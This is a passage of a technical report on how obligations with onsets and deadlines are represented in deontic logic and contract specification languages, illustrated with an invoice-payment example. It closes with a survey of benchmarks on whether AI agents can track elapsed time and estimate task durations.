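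The contract also shows how easily a formula can omit a detail. The formula puts the violation eleven steps after the invoice. If a step is a calendar day, an invoice that arrives on Thursday 1 February 2007 leads to a violation on Monday 12 February, although payment isn't due until the tenth weekday, Thursday 15 February. If a step is a weekday, the payment date is correct, but the model omits Saturdays and Sundays, when the marina must also keep the berth free.

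### Performance before the duty begins

The agent that paid a supplier on 20 February, nine days before invoice 17 arrived, also guessed the amount wrongly. Even if it had sent the correct amount, 4,650 euros, the payment would not have ended the duty under the 2007 rules, because the termination rule requires the duty and the payment to hold on the same day. The duty would still arise on 1 March, and on 1 April the company would be in violation and owe a fine.

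Governatori's later distinction between preemptive and non-preemptive obligations makes this a choice. Let the obligation *o* be in force from step *n* to step *m* of a process *t*, and let $\mathit{State}(t,k)$ be the set of statements true after step *k*. The obligation is violated in these cases:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{non-preemptive:}\quad & o\notin\mathit{State}(t,k)\ \text{ for every } k \text{ with } n\le k\le m\\
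\text{preemptive:}\quad & o\notin\mathit{State}(t,k)\ \text{ for every } k\le m
\end{aligned}
$$

For invoice 17, *n* is day 0 and *m* is day 30. If *o* is "the company makes a transfer of 4,650 euros", it is true only on day −9, so the company has violated a non-preemptive duty but not a preemptive one. If *o* is "the supplier has 4,650 euros from the company for this order", it is still true on day 0, so even the non-preemptive duty is met as soon as it begins. A drafter who wants to exclude advance payments therefore has to describe an act, such as a transfer that quotes the invoice number, because the lasting result of an early payment still holds when the duty begins.

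The preemptive condition has no earliest date. If *o* specifies only the amount, a transfer of 4,650 euros for another bill last October would also satisfy it. A workable rule might count only advance payments that were made after the order and include its number.

*Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health* (2021) combines this choice with persistence to get four types, each with its own operator. The examples here are new.

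| | Duty survives the deadline | Duty ends at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier performance counts | Have a new customer's identity document on file within 30 days | Have a visitor's pass for Friday's meeting |
| Earlier performance does not count | Pay invoice 17 within 30 days | Deliver the cake ordered for the wedding |

A document from last year will do for the customer file, and a pass issued last month will do for Friday. If the document is still missing on day 40, the company still needs it, but a pass that arrives on Saturday is useless.

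Governatori gives the example of a duty to report cash movements before they happen. He treats the obligation as in force when the movement occurs, so an agent that waited for its obligations to come into force would always report too late. It seems simpler to treat this as an ordinary duty that arises when somebody decides to move the cash, has the movement as its deadline, and lapses if the person cancels the plan.

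Newer work on software agents takes the stricter view. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026), on consistency among several cooperating agents, counts an obligation as discharged only if the required effect occurs after the obligation becomes active and by its deadline. The effect must also still hold at the time of the check, so a transfer that the bank has returned wouldn't count. An agent may defer an obligation if policy permits, but the record must include an owner, a condition and a later deadline.

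### Deadlines that can no longer be met

Suppose again that a bank transfer takes four hours, and that the agent has not started one by 21:00 on 31 March. The agent can no longer pay invoice 17 on time, although the deadline is still three hours away. One could say that it has already violated the duty, that it no longer has the duty, or that the duty remains in force until midnight.

The argument that the duty has gone rests on the principle that "ought" implies "can", which is also behind one of Broersen's variants. In *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, Vranas (2007) defends a version in which an agent has an obligation at any given time to do only what it has the ability and the opportunity to do at that time. He argues that obligations correspond to reasons for action, reasons for action to potential actions, and potential actions to ability plus opportunity. At 21:00 the agent may know how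 to make a transfer, but it has no opportunity to make one that arrives by midnight.

Like Broersen's variant, this version lets an agent escape a duty through its own conduct. If the agent locks the company's cash in a fixed deposit on 15 March, it can't pay in March, so on this principle it has no duty to pay in March. A defender can plausibly reply that the agent had the duty until it made the deposit, and did wrong by making it. But this reply puts the violation at 15 March, more than two weeks before the deadline.

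In the wedding cake example, suppose the wedding is at noon, baking and delivery take six hours, and the baker hasn't started by 07:00. Under the 2007 rule, she commits a violation only if her duty still holds when the wedding takes place. If the duty lapsed at 06:00, when it became impossible to perform, there is no violation, and the couple have to pay for a cake they never got. Anyone who lets impossible duties lapse therefore has to change the violation rule too, for example by recording a violation when the baker lets her last chance pass.

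But recording the violation then can be premature. At 08:00 the couple might postpone the wedding to the evening, and the baker could still deliver on time. A fixed date changes only if the creditor extends it, but the bank might also offer a faster transfer at 22:00. A program that had declared a violation at 20:01 would then have to withdraw it.

Vranas (2024) proposes a different condition for what he calls impersonal obligatoriness, where something ought to be the case without being any particular person's task. Something is obligatory at a time only if it is still open, meaning that both it and its opposite are logically compatible with the history of the world so far. Once the supplier has its money, payment is settled and no longer obligatory. If the supplier is still unpaid at 21:00 on 31 March, payment by the deadline is arguably still open, since the history up to then doesn't logically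 exclude a faster transfer. It stops being open at midnight. On that reading, "the supplier ought to have its money by the end of March" holds until the deadline, even though the agent can't get the money there in time.

He gives an example to show that "ought" need not imply "can" in the impersonal case. Each runner in a race has promised to finish first, and each can do so. It is then obligatory that they all tie for first, but they may be unable to coordinate this.

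Ordinary usage doesn't settle whether an obligation requires the ability to fulfil it. The University of Waterloo's *People attribute moral obligation and blame, regardless of ability* reports a study by John Turri and Wesley Buckwalter in which people routinely attributed moral obligations to those who could not fulfil them. In *Does ought imply can?*, Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa dispute that evidence and note that most philosophers accept the principle that "ought" implies "can".

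Much of the disagreement comes from using one word in several senses. As guidance, "pay by midnight" is useless to the agent at 21:00, because it cannot pay by then. The 31 March deadline is still the standard for judging the month's work. Blame depends on why the agent is late. Forgetting the invoice is different from having a bank that was offline all day, which the old German rule on default accepted as an excuse.

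The choice matters less for a persistent duty. The agent can't pay by midnight, but it can pay by 01:00, so even on Vranas's principle for agents it can still have a duty to pay as soon as possible. No such duty remains for the cake, and the baker's best course at 07:00 is to ring the couple. At 21:00 the agent can record, without taking a side in the philosophical debate, that invoice 17 is unpaid, the transfer should start now, the money will be late, and the violation begins at midnight unless the supplier agrees to a later date.

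## Writing onset and deadline in a specification language

A program can track invoice 17 only if the 30-day rule is written in a language it can read. Some of these languages describe acceptable sequences of events and have no term for a duty, while others have terms for the party, the duty and the consequences of failure. The invoice rule is short in all of them, but several can't distinguish the start of the duty from the earliest time for payment, and in most the duty ends at its deadline unless the drafter specifies otherwise.

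### The rule in metric temporal logic

Metric temporal logic (MTL) is a temporal logic whose operators carry time intervals. The invoice rule becomes

$$G(\textit{arrive}\rightarrow F_{[0,30]}\,\textit{pay})$$

where *G* means "always" and $F_{[0,30]}$ means "at some time between 0 and 30 days from now". The if-clause contains the trigger, which fixes the onset, and the interval is the performance window. The earlier temporal formula, with *april* in it, worked only for an invoice that arrived on 1 March, whereas this one works for any date of arrival.

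*A Simple Obligation to Metric Interval Temporal Logic* (Srivathsan and Vishwanath, 2026) evaluates such formulas on lists of events with timestamps. For invoice 17 the list might be (*arrive*, 0), (*pay*, 20), which satisfies the rule. The timestamps should be whole day numbers, so that the period doesn't end at the time of day when the invoice arrived.

In this version of MTL, the operators apply only to later events in the log. Two events can have the same timestamp, so a payment on day 0 still counts if it comes after the arrival in the log. But "always" also skips the event at which evaluation starts. If the arrival of invoice 17 is the first event in the log, the rule doesn't cover it, and the company could leave the invoice unpaid without violating the formula. Starting the log with another event, such as the company giving its rule on 2 February, avoids this.

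The lower end of the interval sets an earliest time. For the supplier that can't accept money before 11 March, the rule becomes

$$G(\textit{arrive}\rightarrow F_{[10,30]}\,\textit{pay})$$

A payment on day 5 doesn't satisfy this formula, but it doesn't violate it either, because the agent can pay again on day 12. A company that wants to forbid early payments has to add the requirement $G(\textit{arrive}\rightarrow G_{[0,10)}\neg\textit{pay})$, which any payment before day 10 violates.

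The interval does not show when the duty began. The duty might arise on 1 March even though the agent can perform it only from 11 March, or it might arise on 11 March and last 20 days. The same payments comply in both cases, so one formula covers both. The difference would matter if the finance director asked on 5 March what the company owed.

### One payment for two invoices

Suppose invoice 17 arrives on day 0 and invoice 18 on day 3, and the company makes a single payment on day 20. The MTL rule is satisfied, because after each arrival a payment follows within 30 days. To require two payments, the events have to name the invoice:

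$$G(\textit{arrive}_{17}\rightarrow F_{[0,30]}\,\textit{pay}_{17})\ \land\ G(\textit{arrive}_{18}\rightarrow F_{[0,30]}\,\textit{pay}_{18})$$

Basic MTL has a fixed, finite list of event names, so a company that doesn't know how many invoices it will receive needs a program that writes a new formula for each one.

The method that Srivathsan and Vishwanath propose shows how the two invoices become one. Their question is whether any sequence of events at all could satisfy a given formula. This is useful for finding rules that conflict, such as the 30-day rule and a rule that forbids payments for 40 days after an invoice arrives. Earlier methods typically translate the formula into an automaton, an abstract machine with states and clocks. The 2026 method avoids that translation and keeps a list of open requirements, each with three parts:

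$$(\text{formula},\ \text{age},\ \text{waiting time})$$

The age is the time since the requirement arose. The waiting time for a payment is a guess at the time left until it is made, and the method tries different guesses.

| Day | If the guess is payment on day 20 | If the guess is payment on day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Age 0, wait 20 | Age 0, wait 28 |
| 12 | Age 12, wait 8 | Age 12, wait 16 |
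| 20 | Age 20, wait 0 | Age 20, wait 8 |

On day 12 the company has 18 days left before the deadline. Neither column contains this number, so a program would have to calculate it by subtracting the age from 30. If day 20 passes without a payment, the guess of day 20 fails, but the guess of day 28 can still succeed. A sequence of events satisfies the formula if at least one set of guesses succeeds.

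For a maintenance obligation, the waiting time is the length of the period rather than a guess. The requirement to keep a positive balance for 30 days starts with a wait of 30, which counts down to the end of the period, and then the requirement disappears. A payment requirement can't disappear this way, because the method doesn't let time run past the guessed moment until the payment has happened.

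A long log could produce more and more open requirements, so Srivathsan and Vishwanath merge those with the same formula. Suppose the guessed payment day for invoice 17 is day 20. When invoice 18 arrives on day 3, the requirement for invoice 17 has 17 days left to wait. A payment 17 days later would also be on time for invoice 18, so the method drops the new requirement. With the interval from 0 to 30, this happens every time, so forty unnumbered invoices never need more than one open requirement.

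With the interval from 10 to 30, the method may have to change the older guess. Suppose it has guessed day 12 for invoice 17, and another invoice arrives on day 5. Day 12 is too early for the newer invoice. If the method guesses day 25 for the newer invoice, a payment that day also falls within the window for invoice 17, so the method moves the older guess to day 25 and keeps one requirement.

These merges are correct for the formula, which requires only that a payment follow each arrival, but they would be wrong for the company's debts because the invoice numbers are missing.

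Srivathsan and Vishwanath call each open requirement an "obligation" and note that earlier work in their field used the word loosely for anything that still needed checking. The word has no deontic meaning here. A formula about a server that restarts within five minutes also produces "obligations", although nobody has a duty to restart the server. Someone who also reads the literature on norms could easily confuse the two senses.

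The choice of interval also affects whether an algorithm can always decide if some infinite sequence of events satisfies a formula. No algorithm can do this for full MTL. One exists for formulas that avoid intervals containing a single point, though it may need memory that grows exponentially with the size of the formula. "Within 30 days" avoids such intervals, but "exactly 30 days after receipt" uses one.

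### Pending verdicts

On 13 March, twelve days after invoice 17 arrived, the company has not paid it. Some continuations of the log satisfy the requirement and others violate it, so a monitor that has only the log so far should return "pending". The result depends on whether the monitor checks the requirement for one invoice or the whole rule.

| Log so far | Requirement for invoice 17 | Whole rule |
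|---|---|---|
| Day 12, no payment | Pending | Pending |
| Day 20, payment | Satisfied | Pending |
| Day 31, no payment | Violated | Violated |
| Day 40, late payment | Violated | Violated |

The rule as a whole is never "satisfied" while the log can continue, because another invoice could always arrive and go unpaid. It was also pending on 20 February, before the agent had any duty to pay. A pending verdict on the rule therefore doesn't show whether the agent has anything to do. A monitor should report each open requirement separately, with its age and deadline.

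The monitor also needs a clock. If the log records only arrivals and payments, and neither occurs after day 12, the log is the same on day 31 as on day 12. A daily log entry, or a timer set for the deadline, would let the monitor detect that the deadline has passed.

### L4

L4 is a programming language for laws and contracts, in which each step names a party and what that party must or may do. The invoice rule could look like this:

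```
PARTY `the supplier`
MAY `deliver the invoice`
HENCE
    PARTY `the company`
    MUST `pay the invoice`
    WITHIN 30
    HENCE FULFILLED
    LEST BREACH BY `the company`
         BECAUSE "did not pay within 30 days"
```

HENCE introduces what happens if the party acts, and LEST what happens if it doesn't. The company's duty begins when the supplier delivers the invoice, and the 30 days count from then. The grammar in the L4 documentation's *Why use L4?* has separate places for UPON, which introduces an event that activates the rule, and IF, which introduces a condition. This would let a drafter distinguish event triggers from state triggers.

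In Legalese's *How obligations unfold*, an L4 rule advances as events arrive and keeps enough state for a program to resume it later. In its example, a seller has 14 days to deliver goods. Delivery on day 10 fulfils the duty. If the next event instead comes on day 20, the result is a breach.

By default, a duty ends when its deadline is missed, because BREACH is an end state. The rule above therefore contains no duty to pay after day 30. To make the duty continue, the drafter has to replace BREACH with another MUST. Legalese's *Module A2*, a lesson on timing and notices, does this for late payments. In its example, a debtor must pay 1,000 within 30 days. If the debtor misses that deadline, it must pay 1,100 within a grace period of 10 days.

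The grace period starts at the first event logged after the missed deadline. In the lesson's test, the debtor pays 1,000 on day 32. This late payment starts a grace period that runs to day 42, so a payment of 1,100 on day 38 is in time. If the first event after the deadline were a payment on day 60, the grace period would apparently run to day 70. If the log had an entry every day, the grace period would start on day 31 and end on day 41. The frequency of log entries shouldn't decide how long a debtor has to pay, so a contract with a fixed grace period needs a timer that goes off when the original deadline passes.

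The debtor in the test also pays 2,100 in total, because the rule doesn't deduct the late 1,000 from the 1,100. This hardly matters in a lesson about timing, but an agent that followed the rule with real money would overpay. A drafter could avoid this by writing the later duty as the unpaid balance plus the fee.

L4 can tie a payment to a particular invoice. According to Legalese, a new name after an action matches whatever value the event carries, while EXACTLY restricts the match to one given value. Paying invoice 18 would not fulfil a duty to pay (EXACTLY `invoice 17`).

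The lesson also converts business days into calendar days by multiplying by seven and dividing by five. Ten business days become 14 calendar days, which is right if there are no holidays. Three business days become 4.2 calendar days, but the third business day after a Friday is the following Wednesday, five days later. The lesson describes the conversion as rough, and a program that pays invoices should use a calendar instead.

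Some contracts set a deadline without a number to convert. For "as soon as practicable", Legalese offers a choice of 1, 7, 14 or 30 days, depending on how strictly the drafter reads the phrase. The choice gives the agent a date, but a court might read the phrase differently.

Legalese's *Regulative rules* lists WITHIN as the keyword for a relative deadline but gives no keyword for an earliest time. A drafter could probably use PROVIDED, which adds a condition to the action, so that the rule accepts only payments made on or after 11 March.

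### DeoTEL

DeoTEL is a logic for duties over time that Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, designed so that existing logic-programming software can run it. It represents a lasting obligation by a "repeater", a marker that the program copies from each step to the next until something stops it. For a result *l* and a deadline event *δ*, the definitions are

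$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{achievement:}\quad A_\delta(l) &:= \mathrm{Rep}_{\{\delta,l\}}\big((\delta\lor l)\rightarrow O\,l\big)\\
\text{maintenance:}\quad M_\delta(l) &:= \mathrm{Rep}_{\{\delta\}}(O\,l)
\end{aligned}
$$

The events in the small brackets stop the repeater, and *O* means "it is obligatory now that". The rule for invoice 17 is "always, if invoice 17 arrives, $A_\delta(\textit{pay}_{17})$", where *δ* means "today is 31 March". The deadline is an event rather than a number of days, so another program has to calculate the date.

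If the company never pays, the rule produces these states:

| Date | Is the repeater active? | Does "*O* pay" hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | No | No |
| 15 March | Yes | No |
| 31 March | Yes | Yes, and the company violates it |
| 1 April | No | No |

The formula "*O* pay" appears only when the company pays or the deadline arrives. Soldà and colleagues do this so that the program records one fulfilment or one violation for each obligation. But an agent that searched for formulas beginning with *O* would find nothing on 15 March and might conclude that it had no duty, the same mistake that left the finance director with the wrong figures in the earlier example. The agent should look for the start of the repeater instead, because that is when the duty begins.

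The choice of *δ* also determines the last day on which the company can pay on time. A payment in the same step as *δ* still counts, so with daily steps *δ* has to be 31 March. If *δ* were "1 April has begun", as in the branching-time definitions, the company could pay on 1 April without a violation.

The repeater for a maintenance obligation produces a new duty at every step, even after a violation. A customer who is overdrawn on day 20 therefore still has a duty to restore the balance on day 21.

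DeoTEL also distinguishes a false statement from one for which there is no evidence. A violation requires explicit information that the company did not pay. If the bank's records for 31 March are missing, the program can conclude that payment was obligatory that day, but not whether the company paid. The accounts department should probably ask the bank before it reports a violation.

A rule can cancel a repeater. For example, if the supplier withdraws invoice 17 on 15 March, a rule can stop the company's repeater from then on, so no violation follows on 31 March. The repeater also stops if the deadline passes without a payment, so a drafter who wants the duty to continue must add a rule under which the violation starts another repeater. Soldà and colleagues use the same technique for a fine payable by the end of the month.

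DeoTEL was tested on duties that come into conflict at a deadline. In the example, people who test positive for a disease must stay in quarantine until they test negative. Those who test positive while in quarantine must also report their quarantine before they test negative. But anyone breaking quarantine is forbidden to report being in it. Suppose someone puts off the report, leaves quarantine, and is still out when the negative test arrives. Reporting is then both obligatory and forbidden. Standard deontic logic treats this as a contradiction. DeoTEL accepts it as long as the program establishes whether the person reported, because that determines which of the two rules the person broke.

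### The start and deadline in GUCON

Akaichi and colleagues extended the GUCON framework with times, so that each obligation has a start time and a deadline. The invoice rule would have the condition "the company received invoice *x* at time *t*", a start time of *t* and a deadline 30 days after *t*. Because *x* stands for a particular invoice, one payment can't cover two invoices.

Akaichi and colleagues describe the start time as the time from which the obligation applies, which makes it the onset. It is also the earliest moment at which performance counts, because they define an obligation as fulfilled only if the action happens between the start time and the deadline.

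The two moments differ for the supplier that can't accept money until 11 March. With a start time of 1 March, GUCON would count a payment on 5 March as fulfilment, although the bank would return it. With a start time of 11 March, it would not count the early payment, but on 5 March the obligation would have none of the framework's five states (active, fulfilled, violated, expired and not satisfied). A program that listed active obligations would then miss invoice 17. The rule's condition is already true by that date, so the information is in the database, but it has no label.

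The definition also contains what looks like a mistake about whether a rule may have both times. It includes the constraint

$$(t_{\textit{start}}=-\infty)\ \oplus\ (t_{\textit{deadline}}=\infty)$$

where the infinities mean that a time is undefined. The sign ⊕ usually means "one or the other, but not both". On that reading, every obligation must lack exactly one of its times, and nobody could write the invoice rule. Yet the doctor's duty to sign a report within 12 hours of a patient's discharge has both times, and so do several of the paper's test cases. The accompanying text forbids only leaving both undefined. The intended constraint is therefore almost certainly that at least one of the two must be defined.

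GUCON also treats an "expired" obligation as no longer enforceable. This suits a hospital rule that no longer serves a purpose, but not an unpaid bill. To keep payment of invoice 17 enforceable in April, the company would need another rule with its own start time.

### Four dates for each contractual duty

Derivatives are financial contracts that can last for decades, and the parties may change payment dates along the way. Clack and Vanca (2018), in *Temporal Aspects of Smart Contracts for Financial Derivatives*, examined the standard agreement for derivatives to find out what a program that performs these contracts has to represent. They give each obligation a start date (when a party incurs it), a due date, a discharged date, an optional end date and a list of revised due dates.

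| Date | Invoice 17 | Wedding cake ordered on 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 March | 1 June |
| Due | 31 March | 12 June |
| Revised due | 15 April, if the supplier agrees | None |
| Discharged | The day the company pays | The day the baker delivers |
| End | None | 12 June |

The end date records how long a duty lasts if it isn't performed. Invoice 17 has no end date, so the duty to pay it lasts until the company pays. The duty to deliver the cake ends with the wedding. An agent that read these fields wouldn't have to guess whether a late delivery was still useful.

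The list of revised dates keeps the history of a change. If the supplier agrees on 20 March to wait until 15 April, the record still contains the original due date and the start date. Clack and Vanca also want the program to store the reason for each change, because clauses in the agreement can depend on why somebody set an earlier date.

They also call an obligation "discharged" when its end date passes without performance. In this report's terms, the duty has lapsed, since discharge requires performance. If the baker never delivers and the program enters 12 June as the discharged date, the record looks the same as if the cake had arrived on time. A separate field recording why the duty ended would prevent this.

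The due date in this scheme is what this reference calls the deadline, because a party that performs after it may face a sanction. The due date doesn't separately record when the creditor may demand payment, so a single due date can't represent a German debt that is due weeks before the debtor is in default.

A specification can express the missing moment as a right of the supplier. Clack and Vanca give each right a time when it becomes active and a time for each use. The supplier's right to demand payment would become active on 10 February, and a warning on 5 March would be a use of it. L4 could express this with a MAY for the supplier, followed by whatever duty the warning creates for the company.

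Clack and Vanca treat vague deadlines differently from L4. For words such as "promptly", which a court would interpret afterwards, they suggest running simulations with different values, such as one day and two business days. If the contract's outcome changes, the parties know that the vague word matters and can replace it.

### Whether temporal logic is enough

Like the earlier temporal formula, the MTL rule contains no "ought". Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that such formulas may be unsuitable for legal norms. His argument is about linear temporal logic (LTL), which has "always" and "eventually" but no time intervals. He points out that people can break a norm and make up for the breach, and that norms also contain permissions, which can determine which other duties apply.

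His example is an invented privacy law modelled on Australian legislation. It has three sections:

- Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before looking at it is a defence.
- Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

A company without a court order collects personal and medical information on the same day. It then destroys the personal information unread. That excuses the illegal collection of personal information, but the company never had permission to collect it, so collecting the medical information was illegal too. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and they all agreed. (He calls this a pseudo-empirical check, since only a court could settle the matter.)

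He writes the law in LTL using *A* for collecting personal information, *B* for destroying it, *C* for having a court order and *D* for collecting medical information. A prohibition on *A* is $G\neg A$, "*A* never happens". In deontic logic, permission usually means the absence of a prohibition, and the negation of $G\neg A$ is $FA$, "*A* happens at some time". He defines $\neg A\otimes B$ as true if *A* never happens, or if *A* happens and *B* happens then or later.

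| Formula | Intended meaning | Why the company's conduct satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| $\neg C\rightarrow(\neg A\otimes B)$ | Without an order, collecting is forbidden, but destruction makes up for it | The company collects and then destroys |
| $C\rightarrow FA$ | With an order, collecting is permitted | There is no order |
| $G\neg A\rightarrow G\neg D$ | If personal collection is forbidden, so is medical collection | The company does collect personal information |
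| $FA\rightarrow FD$ | If personal collection is permitted, so is medical collection | The company collects both |

All four formulas are true, so a program would report that the company complied. The error comes from using $FA$ for "*A* is permitted". With that formula, the fact that the company collected personal information counts as permission to collect it, so the prohibition on collecting medical information no longer applies.

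The same translation also turns two permissions into requirements, so companies that have done nothing wrong can violate them. A company that gets a court order and decides not to use it violates $C\rightarrow FA$, because it never collects anything. One that uses its order but collects no medical information violates $FA\rightarrow FD$.

Governatori says this shows that one translation fails, not that LTL fails in general. He also notes that the same paradox arises in standard deontic logic, so adding an "ought" operator isn't enough by itself to avoid it. He suspects that the problem affects any logic that counts something as permitted whenever it happens in at least one situation that is more or less lawful.

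A different LTL formula does give the right answer in this case:

$$G\big((A\land\neg C)\rightarrow FB\big)\ \land\ G(D\rightarrow C)$$

It requires anyone who collects personal information without an order to destroy that information, either at that time or later. It also prohibits collecting medical information without an order. The company violates this prohibition on the day it collects the medical information. A company that has an order but doesn't use it violates neither requirement.

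But a person had to work out that a court order is the only source of permission. If parliament later allowed collection with the patient's consent, someone would have to notice that both halves of the formula needed changing. Governatori makes a similar objection to a more extreme approach, in which people list every lawful sequence of events and derive the formulas from the list. By then, he says, they have already done the legal reasoning themselves. The formula also doesn't distinguish a company that never collected anything from one that collected illegally and then made up for it, although he regards the latter as less than ideal.

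The 30-day rule alone doesn't have this problem because it contains no permission, but the problem could arise if the company added rules about lateness. Suppose the agent may pay late only if the supplier agrees, a 40-euro fee makes up for paying late without agreement, and the agent must warn the supplier of any delay unless it is permitted to pay late. The agent then pays late without agreement, adds the fee and sends no warning. If a formula treated paying late as permission to pay late, the missing warning would not count as a violation.

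With DeoTEL, a program could do more of the reasoning. Soldà and colleagues prove that a restricted part of their logic can be translated into LTL with only a moderate increase in size, so tools for temporal logic can check the result. The translation represents "payment is obligatory" and "the company pays" as separate statements, so formulas can refer to a duty whether or not anyone performs it. The logic also defines permission explicitly, as evidence against a prohibition, instead of inferring it from what people do.

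Temporal logic therefore seems sufficient for checking a log once a person or another program has worked out which duties apply, but it is poorly suited to working them out when permissions, exceptions and compensation interact. Clack and Vanca reach a compatible view from the wording of financial contracts. They find time, duties and actions so closely connected there that they doubt a separate temporal logic would be appropriate.

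For the agent's invoices, the practical choice depends on which of the times the company needs to keep apart:

| Language | Onset | Earliest time | When the creditor may demand | Deadline | Persistence after the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL | Trigger in the if-clause, with no record of a duty | Lower end of the interval | Not represented | Upper end of the interval | Needs another formula |
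| L4 | Start of the step | No keyword of its own | A separate MAY for the creditor | WITHIN | Needs a new duty under LEST |
| DeoTEL | Start of the repeater | No place in the standard definition | Not represented | Event that stops the repeater | Needs a new repeater |
| GUCON | Start time | Same start time | Not represented | Deadline field | Needs another rule |
| Clack and Vanca | Start date | No field | A separate right for the creditor | Due date, with revisions | Lasts until performance or the end date |

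## Whether AI agents can tell and control time

Knowing when an obligation arises and when it is due helps an agent only if it can relate those times to the current time. Suppose it is 19:30 on 31 March and invoice 17, due by midnight, is unpaid. A bank transfer takes four hours, so the agent has to start it by 20:00, and it must first answer a query about the supplier's bank details. The agent needs four abilities: telling the current time (19:30), knowing how much time has elapsed (six hours since it last checked the company's balance), forecasting how long a task will take (about 20 minutes for the query), and adjusting its work to the time left (by putting off other tasks).

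A language model has no clock of its own. According to *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), a model producing text has learned from its training data how long tasks take people, and its prompt can include the current time. But it can't observe its own speed or how long it has been running, which both depend on things outside the prompt. The same 200 tokens (short pieces of text) of program code might take 4 seconds on a powerful chip and 20 seconds on a cheaper one. Codex and Claude Code, the coding harnesses of OpenAI and Anthropic, partly fill this gap by letting an agent call a tool to check the clock.

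### Checking whether a deadline has passed

The simplest use of a clock is to compare the time with a deadline. In November 2025, Marín tested this in *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs* on small models with 2.8 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One of the eight questions describes a chemical spill that needs a response team within 20 minutes. The alert went out 25 minutes ago, and the model must decide whether the team can still arrive in time. Every question included both times, so the model only had to compare them.

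Three models (Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B and Phi-3-mini) answered every question correctly when the prompts were conversational. When Marín rephrased the prompts and required a strict yes or no, their scores fell to 62.5%, 37.5% and 75%. Two others, Jamba-1.5-mini and RWKV-6, always answered yes, so they would recommend acting even after a deadline had passed.

These figures are rough because the test had only eight questions, so each answer changes a score by 12.5 percentage points. Marín also gives the two models that always answered yes a score of 0%, although yes was the right answer to half the questions, so they should have scored 50%. He concludes that models can't reliably learn to check deadlines by predicting text, even with extra training, but so small a test is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

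A later result also counts against that conclusion. In *ChronoState* (August 2026), Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, to choose an action in cases such as an approaching deadline, an expired piece of stored data or an unfinished background job. They reported that it chose correctly 98.9% of the time when the prompt contained timestamps. Another version received the elapsed time as a number through a separate channel inside the model, instead of as text. It scored 93.1% on the standard test but only about 51% on a type of question missing from its training. So a small model can learn these comparisons, but it may not carry them over to new kinds of problem. Siavoshian and colleagues say that ordinary code is more reliable for simple deadline checks.

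### Knowing how much time has elapsed

An agent also has to judge whether something it looked up earlier is still true. If it checked the company's balance on 1 March and the finance director asks on 20 March whether there is enough money for invoice 17, it should check again. If she asks for the supplier's postal address two minutes after the agent looked it up, another lookup is a waste.

In October 2025, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested this judgment in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, using a dataset called TicToc. It contains 1,864 conversations between a user and an agent, in 76 settings that range from archives, which hardly change, to stock markets. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier lookup or by calling the tool again. Each has three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. At least five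 people judged each version on whether the agent should call the tool again, and the test uses the 3,016 versions on which their preference was clear.

A model's score is the average of how often it looked again when people wanted it to and how often it relied on the old answer when people preferred that. A model that always looks again gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

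Without timestamps, the three versions of a conversation look identical, and the best of the 18 models scored just above 55%. Even with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. The 18 included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and open models from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families.

Scores hardly improved when the prompt stated the length of the gap, so subtracting one time from another doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. Adding timestamps made most models look things up more often, even when people thought it unnecessary. The Qwen3 models could write out their reasoning before answering, but they cited a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases. Models also looked things up more often in longer conversations, perhaps because they treated the number of messages as a sign of how much time had passed.

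A general reminder to be aware of the time elapsed had little effect. Detailed example rules helped o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Cheng and colleagues also further trained some open models, with at most 8 billion parameters, on part of the dataset, and these models improved greatly. This suggests that the poor scores reflect how developers had trained these models more than a fixed limit on what they can do.

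In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) studied newer agents in October 2026: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code. The benchmark's 222 tasks come from 18 existing test collections and include science questions, programming, office work on a computer and automated research. For 23 of the tasks, they asked each agent afterward how long the work had taken.

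When the agents could see the finished session, they estimated the elapsed time fairly accurately. Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07 (a factor of 2 would mean half or double the true time). When the researchers removed timestamps and other signs of time from the transcript, the typical error rose to a factor of 5.4 for Sol and about 2.6 for Astra and Fable. The increase for Sol and Astra came mostly from short science questions. These agents evidently work out the elapsed time from evidence such as file dates and the recorded durations of tool calls. If a harness deleted that evidence when it shortened a long transcript, the agent could lose track of how long it had been working.

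Garikaparthi's 2026 results show that older models can badly misjudge how long tasks take when they have little information to base an estimate on. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took 8 seconds. On longer tasks with tools, it estimated 30 seconds for work that had taken 10 minutes.

### Forecasting how long a task will take

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked the three agents to forecast, in minutes, how long each of the 222 tasks would take. In a separate session, each agent then did the task with no time limit.

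| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Share of forecasts that were too high | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | Factor of 3.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | Factor of 2.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | Factor of 2.6 |

Although the medians were identical, the agents' forecasts varied by task, rising roughly in proportion to how long the tasks took. Sol's error was largely a consistent overestimate by a factor of about three, so a harness could probably improve its forecasts by dividing them by three.

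Two older agents seemed to give a stock estimate of how long their work would take. In a preliminary study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 predicted about an hour and a half for most programming tasks. Opus took 85 minutes on average, so its estimate looked accurate, but GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes.

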